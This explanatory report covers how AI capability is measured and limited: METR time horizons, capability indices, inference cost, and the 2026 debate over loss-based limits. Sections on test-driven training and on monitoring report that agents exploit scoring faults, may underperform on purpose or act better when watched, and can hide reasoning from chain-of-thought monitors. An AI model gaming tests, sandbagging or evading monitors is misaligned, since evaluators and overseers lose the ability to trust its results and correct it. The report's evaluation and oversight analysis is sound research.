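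METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two contestants and estimates by a language model to estimate that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

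Six AI models then worked on the code from a record set in March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. METR repeated the promising results because random variation in training time had made some changes look better than they were. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target.

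The figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models even change order in the first row. METR's agents also used their chips inefficiently, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. The test doesn't cover people working with agents, who may do better than either alone. If agents come to give better value at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the measure will stop working. The measure's main advantage is that it counts the agent's spending, which a simple pass or fail leaves out.

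### A capability has a price

Suppose an attempt at some task costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time, and a program can check the result. On average, a success costs $1/0.02, or $50. If a person charges $500 for the same task, the model is useful, even though it would score 2% on a test that allows one attempt. At a success rate of 0.1%, a success would cost $1,000 and the person would be cheaper. A complete answer to whether a model can do a task therefore has to include the number of attempts, the amount of reasoning and a way to check the result.

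Forecasts also depend on the price they assume. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that the cost of a unit of inference fell by about 90% over 18 months. If that continued and nothing else changed, a task that a model can do for $1,000 today would cost $100 in 18 months and $1 in four and a half years. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give dates several years apart if one means the first success at any price and the other means routine use. Someone worried about a single dangerous success needs to know what a well-funded group could achieve with the most it would pay, while an employer needs to know what the task would ordinarily cost.

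### Rules for what happens after training

A rule based on training compute can count reinforcement learning, as California's does, but it misses capability gained by using more compute when the model answers. Ansari examined twenty measures that governments or companies could apply at that stage and rated how ready each one is.

| Purpose | Commercial basis exists now | Two to three years away | Further away |
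|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Count tokens per request; count reasoning tokens separately; record the region that served a request; identify the account | Log which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each request activates | Measure energy per request (speculative) |
| Verify the records | Signed records of agents' actions; reports of capability tests; logs of sources used; readable reasoning | Proof from the hardware that a model ran in a protected environment | Cryptographic proof of the computation; a certificate for each output (both five to ten years) |
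| Enforce limits | Access licences; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolated tools; an off-switch | None | None |

Fifteen of the twenty are in the first column, which means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. For example, companies count reasoning tokens to bill for them, and a regulator could use the same counts to notice an account that uses unusually many on one task. But the counts would not show whether the customer was proving a theorem or planning an attack. Finding out would mean reading the requests, which intrudes on users' privacy far more than inspecting a training run does. A careful attacker could also spread the work over many accounts.

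Most of these measures depend on the company that runs the model. Ansari judged none of them adequate against a state that runs its own model and does not cooperate. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, and someone who runs open weights on their own chips avoids the provider's meters and limits. For open-weight models, the best time to act is before the developer publishes them. A regulator could require tests at several levels of compute, including more RL and many repeated attempts, to estimate how much capability a well-funded user could add later.

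## Measuring capability directly: benchmark indices and task length

A new benchmark, or test of what models can do, is often so hard that every model scores near the bottom. As models improve, it separates weak ones from strong ones for a while. It then saturates, meaning that the best models all score near the top and their scores differ mostly by chance. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

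Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this cycle in MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. On a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

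Scores on a new benchmark can't simply continue the old benchmark's curve, because there is no obvious way to convert between the two sets of scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this also rules out long-range forecasts, since nobody has yet written the tests that would challenge the models of 2035. High scores can also mislead. By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

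### Putting different tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets a longer trend by combining tests that overlap. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. The chance that a model passes an item on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When c equals d, the model passes half the items. Researchers start with only the scores, and a computer searches for the values of c, d and s that best fit all of them at once.

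Suppose s is 1 for two benchmarks. Model X scores 50% on the easy one, and model Z scores 50% on the hard one. Model Y was tested on both and scored 88% and 12%. By the formula, Y's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 4 units apart. Z is therefore 4 units more capable than X, although they were not tested on the same benchmark. This comparison requires Y or another model that was tested on both.

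The formula uses only the difference between c and d, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. The index therefore has no natural zero, and a model that scores 150 is not 25% more capable than one that scores 120. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by the same factor, but ten points may matter a great deal to an employer at one place on the scale and very little at another. A single score also doesn't show a model's strengths and weaknesses, and it depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

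Anthropic's internal version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company combined its own results with Epoch AI's public data. Few models and tests appear in both datasets, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with a public one.

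Most of the benchmarks in AECI were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. When s is 1 in the formula, a model that improves from 0 to 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty raises its score from 50% to 73%, but one that improves from 4 to 5 units above it only goes from 98.2% to 99.3%, a gain that a few faulty questions could hide. An index built from many tests therefore stays useful longer than any one of them, but only if someone keeps adding hard ones.

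### Using human working time as the scale

METR's time horizon rates each task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

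p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This is the ECI formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty.

The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^s equals one quarter. If s is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview is close to this ratio. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts its 50% horizon at roughly 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

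A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each do one. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

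### From two seconds to a working week

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 managed tasks that take a person about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of almost an hour. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and repeated the measurements, which reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (METR 2026). Much of the difference came from the change in tasks. GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer on the new set, while those of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter.

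| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Width of interval in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 3.7 |

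Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) explains that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours and then corrected a mistake in the fit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) introduced a new version with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubled every seven months.

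Growth in the ECI implies a similar rate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The rule came from comparing the two measures on the same models, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

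### Wide intervals, steadier trend

METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's measurement alone therefore could not show whether the model was well ahead of the trend or behind it.

The interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR had too few harder ones to find where it would start to fail. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR's January 2026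 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Most human times in the November version are also estimates.

Errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks affect the trend in time horizons less than they affect any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart shifts up or down and its slope stays the same.

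An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its own peers, so its results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The robustness check addresses part of this criticism, since a uniformly unusual sample would not change the growth rate, but it can't show that success on METR's tasks carries over to other work.

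### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR chooses tasks that are self-contained and that a program can score. In most jobs, the goal may change halfway through, colleagues have to agree, and people may dispute whether the work was good. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The longer ones averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on the less messy ones.

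The November version included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. But they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

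Better evidence comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

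Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough comparison:

| OpenAI's real research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks but from a far lower level, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, Naam reaches a similar result from OpenAI's more detailed figures, with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the ECI gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. AI could therefore be improving very fast at real research while barely becoming more dependable.

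Some of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's testers see each task for the first time, like a new employee, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A task that OpenAI's staff rate at one hour could therefore count as several hours on METR's scale. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a three- to fourfold gap. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate progress.

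### Training towards the test

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and METR mostly tests this kind of work. Developers may therefore improve models' scores on METR's tasks faster than they improve models in general, even if they never train on those tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of task that models could complete varied widely between them. This suggests that the growth is not confined to software, but the tests in those fields also mostly cover work with clear answers.

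Agents can also cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR looks for this with automatic searches and human reviewers. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the program had scored as successes, according to Metavert. Without review, scores would be most inflated on the longest tasks, which most influence the latest estimates.

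Scores can also be too low, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose. A low score would then be weak evidence of what the model could do elsewhere. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks while solving much harder ones, but a model that consistently pretended to be less capable would be difficult to detect from scores alone. A high score is more informative if evaluators have checked for cheating and found none, since a model can't pass by pretending to be more capable than it is.

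### Forecasting from a trend

A forecaster can extend a line through past scores without knowing what caused them. Trend forecasts are therefore easy to make, and people who disagree about scaling laws or algorithms can still agree on one. But the causes can change without any sign in the earlier scores. Since reasoning models appeared, the ECI frontier has risen more than twice as fast as the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models. Extending the slower line for two years would have given a forecast 16 points too low, or about three doublings of the time horizon by the rule of thumb.

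Recent forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, when the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made her own forecasts. Within weeks, those for software engineering felt much too conservative, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In April, Lee calculated that AI systems would manage week-long tasks in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. METR reported that they had done so in November 2026, though on a different set of tasks.

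The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of trend. Starting from a horizon of one working week (40 hours), a horizon of one month (160 hours) is two doublings away, and one of a year (2,000 hours) is 5.6. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach those lengths in about 7 and 20 months. At the old rate, it will take about 14 and 40 months. METR found that an exponential fitted its 2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had not begun to slow, but growth could still slow later. If compute growth slows, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model, horizons could grow more slowly than the present trend.

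### Safeguards that depend on capability

A rule can set its limit on capability instead of compute. Such a rule covers a small model that turns out to be dangerous, and it still applies when better training methods produce the same capability with less compute. Leading developers have adopted such rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which tie stronger safeguards to particular capabilities.

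One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring AI development throughout the company. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that by October capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. That estimate puts AI's own contribution somewhat short of the threshold, but according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra interprets the report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

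The disagreement is partly about wording and partly about evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides whether it has been crossed, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators such as METR still depend on companies for access, although Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

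A threshold also needs a precise test. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. On METR's tasks, a 50% horizon of two weeks is only one doubling away. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, a government that waited for 80% reliability would act about seven months later at the current rate. A government that tested AI on real projects with changing requirements might wait much longer. Officials would have to choose the kind of task, the success rate and the budget in advance to avoid arguing about them after seeing the result.

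Governments have begun to test models themselves, but mostly with the developers' consent. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. The laws in California and New York don't make developers submit each model to a government test. According to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. The federal government has stronger powers, which it used in June to restrict exports of two Anthropic models.

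Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, some before release, but no British law requires developers to take part. The EU leaves most of the testing to developers. Those that sign its Code of Practice agree to define levels of risk by capability and to report to the Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The Commission can evaluate models itself, but developers don't need its approval to release them.

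The time available limits what any of these bodies can learn. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon with tasks it already has, and writing and timing new tasks takes far longer. Tests tied to a model's release also miss models that a company uses only internally. The scores METR examined at Anthropic included those of three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

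## From prediction error to capability, and which of them to limit

If a model's abilities could be reliably predicted from its loss, developers and regulators could act on a loss forecast before training. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether this is possible. The question became practical in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits tied to loss and Anthropic's chief science officer argued that loss alone was the wrong thing to limit.

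### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. One example is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose similarly only at 68 billion.

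*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed emergent abilities to the way tests are scored. Over 92% of those reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other checks only whether the model gave its highest probability to the right option. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its score rose smoothly with model size.

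A short calculation shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Suppose an answer takes k steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^k. The loss on a step is −ln p, so this probability equals e^(−k × loss).

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
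| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 61% |

Someone who tested only the 50-step task would see almost no successes until accuracy per step was well above 90%, and then the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

But many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a burglar who opens nine of ten locks still can't get in. For these tasks the jump in performance is real, whatever its cause. Scoring with partial credit makes the jump easier to foresee, but only if someone already knows which task to watch and measures the separate steps while the system still fails the whole task.

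The formula also leaves out the model's ability to correct itself. If a model makes a mistake in 20% of steps but corrects half of those mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 90%, and its success on ten steps rises from 11% to 35%. A model could learn to do this in RL without becoming any better at predicting ordinary text.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later compared abilities with loss directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On several sets of exam questions and school mathematics problems, scores hardly changed until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they rose. On the exam questions, this happened even with scoring that gave partial credit,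 which is evidence against the view that all jumps come from the scoring.

So loss can be a good guide to ability among models that share their training text and methods, but it is a weaker guide otherwise. Arkil Patel, who studies how to predict the results of training, warns that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a particular task. One reason is that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% but a wrong one 45% answers incorrectly, even though it has a lower loss on the right answer than a model that answers correctly by giving the right option 30% and no other option more than 25%. Patel is looking for a measure as smooth as loss but tied to one task, using worked solutions written by people or strong models. Such a measure could help developers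 predict an ability they already worry about, but not one that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss (also called log-perplexity) of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its internal code. He linked levels of loss to abilities that people noticed afterwards. The probabilities in the table follow from these losses.

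| Loss | Model | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to build reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Models of 2026 | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | About 50% | Unknown |

The list starts at GPT-3.5 because predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on a different mix of text. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made the same point more bluntly in a comment that thezvi quotes. The table therefore records what happened at OpenAI, and can't be used to predict which abilities will appear at the next loss.

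Pachocki still wants to use loss to set limits, mainly because he thinks pretraining creates abilities that are hard to predict, which prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw out. Researchers can also still use loss to compare models after many benchmarks have saturated. And Pachocki expects that AI could start making major discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results.

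Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not name a first limit or a date.

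Pachocki also listed four weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. Loss also leaves out advances made after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on OpenAI's code.

The unknown floor makes it hard to space a series of limits. If the floor were 0.60, for example, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.68 to 0.64 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. If so, evenly spaced limits would become less cautious as models became more capable.

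### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, answered on 4 December, welcoming the disclosure and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and its own units.

Kaplan's main evidence concerns OpenAI's models. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these models' losses and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The last two columns of the table show how two invented limits would apply to the models, one forbidding a loss below 0.88 and the other an AECI score above 140.

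| Model | Loss | AECI | Loss limit of 0.88 | AECI limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The loss limit rules out GPT-4.5, which many users found disappointing, and allows o3, the most capable of the four models. The two limits give the same result only for GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and o3, AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, and much of the AECI gain came from RL.

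According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A very low loss is good evidence that a model can do a lot, but a safety limit depends on evidence of what a model can't do, and a higher loss is poor evidence of that.

The comparison is a little unfair to Pachocki, who had pointed out this weakness himself and wanted to combine loss with other measurements. GPT-4.5 also had less reasoning training than o3. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same RL, it might well have overtaken o3, and a limit on loss is meant to cover this kind of undeveloped potential. But a developer could comply with the limit by stopping pretraining at a loss of 0.881, then add as much RL as it liked to a base stronger than o3's.

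### What the limits would encourage

Kaplan also worries that developers would game a limit on loss, as Goodhart's law predicts. Developers normally try to lower their models' loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to keep the official figure high. They could leave text resembling the test data out of pretraining and add it later, or end "pretraining" early and continue the same kind of training under another name. Pachocki concedes that new methods can blur the line between phases of training.

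Kaplan's preferred measure has a similar weakness. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the public index overestimate some models. It also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, but it does this to reduce a different bias, from developers publishing only their favourable results. Under a capability limit, developers would instead be tempted to make their models score too low. Neither independent leaderboards nor Epoch AI can test a model that a company keeps to itself, so a limit on internal models would need auditors inside the company.

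A limit on pretraining could also change how developers build models. They might pretrain smaller models and rely more on RL, which can teach agents to chase rewards in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has some evidence that this would be a bad exchange. On its automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, ITHome reports these scores for recent models, in order of increasing size:

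| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is weak evidence about cause because it covers only four models, which may differ in more than size. Kaplan cautions that models have become more aware of being tested, so a better score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. When the limit ended, they would use those methods on the next model, and part of the delayed progress could arrive at once. The same objection applies to a capability limit, unless that limit also restricts research.

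Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes a combination of measures:

- a capability index such as ECI, applied after all training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors embedded in the companies
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor

Anthropic had already published some of the figures this would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

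### How far to trust the curve

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 would take around three years at the slower rate and five or six months at the faster one.

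The early line is only a rough summary, however. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. An average over the whole period describes neither part well, and a forecast based on the recent rate relies on less than a year of data.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports this, thinks it unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He also mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict. If the new one used 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making that part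 of the curve look too flat. It would not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests a remedy for comparisons between companies, which is to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, with 3.2 bytes per token, and another's has a loss of 0.90 nats per token, with 4 bytes per token. The first model's loss is 0.36 bits per byte and the second's is 0.32, so the second is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token.

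This correction doesn't deal with differences in training data. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from routine decisions such as how much code to include. More code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's code even if the model became no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten benchmarks instead of loss to compare training recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were small, at up to 10^19 operations. If data matters as much in large runs, it is the main source of progress there too, and loss on one fixed text is least reliable for comparing models trained on different data.

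OpenAI could reduce the doubt by publishing losses on several kinds of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark for this that covers 546 domains, because a single average hides differences between them. A similar fall in loss on law, medicine and fiction would be hard to explain by extra code. The mathematical results of 2026 and the faster growth in time horizons suggest that models did improve quickly that year, but they don't show that pretraining improved seven times as fast as before.

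Capability indices have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a shared measurement flaw might explain both, because people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. Even so, the contrast with loss is informative. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in 2024, as one would expect if reasoning models and RL caused the acceleration, so loss alone would not have revealed it.

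### Choosing a limit

The strongest reason to limit loss is that it allows earlier action. By the time a company has measured a model's capabilities, the model exists, staff may be using it and someone could steal its parameters. A loss limit can stop pretraining before then. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which abilities to test, which matters if nobody expects the next important ability.

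Loss may also matter for monitoring in a way that a capability score does not capture. ITHome reports Kaplan's concession that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when instructed to. If two models have the same AECI, chain-of-thought monitoring might therefore reveal less about the one that depends more on pretraining. This supports Pachocki's choice of a monitoring milestone as the condition for going further. Kaplan replies that separate monitoring models, made stronger as the main models grow, can still help catch specific misconduct such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with a test.

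A loss limit alone would have missed too much. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss could have let through most of the company's progress in almost three years. A capability limit would have caught much of that progress, whether it came from pretraining, RL or better data. But it would still miss abilities that the benchmarks don't test and abilities that users add later with more RL or more attempts per question.

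Outside commentators mostly want loss to be one measure among several. Cotra called it a natural quantity to track and set limits on. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus was unsure it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. thezvi thinks loss figures can be useful even before anyone can compare them across companies, because at first the change from one model to the next within a company matters most. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving as to loss.

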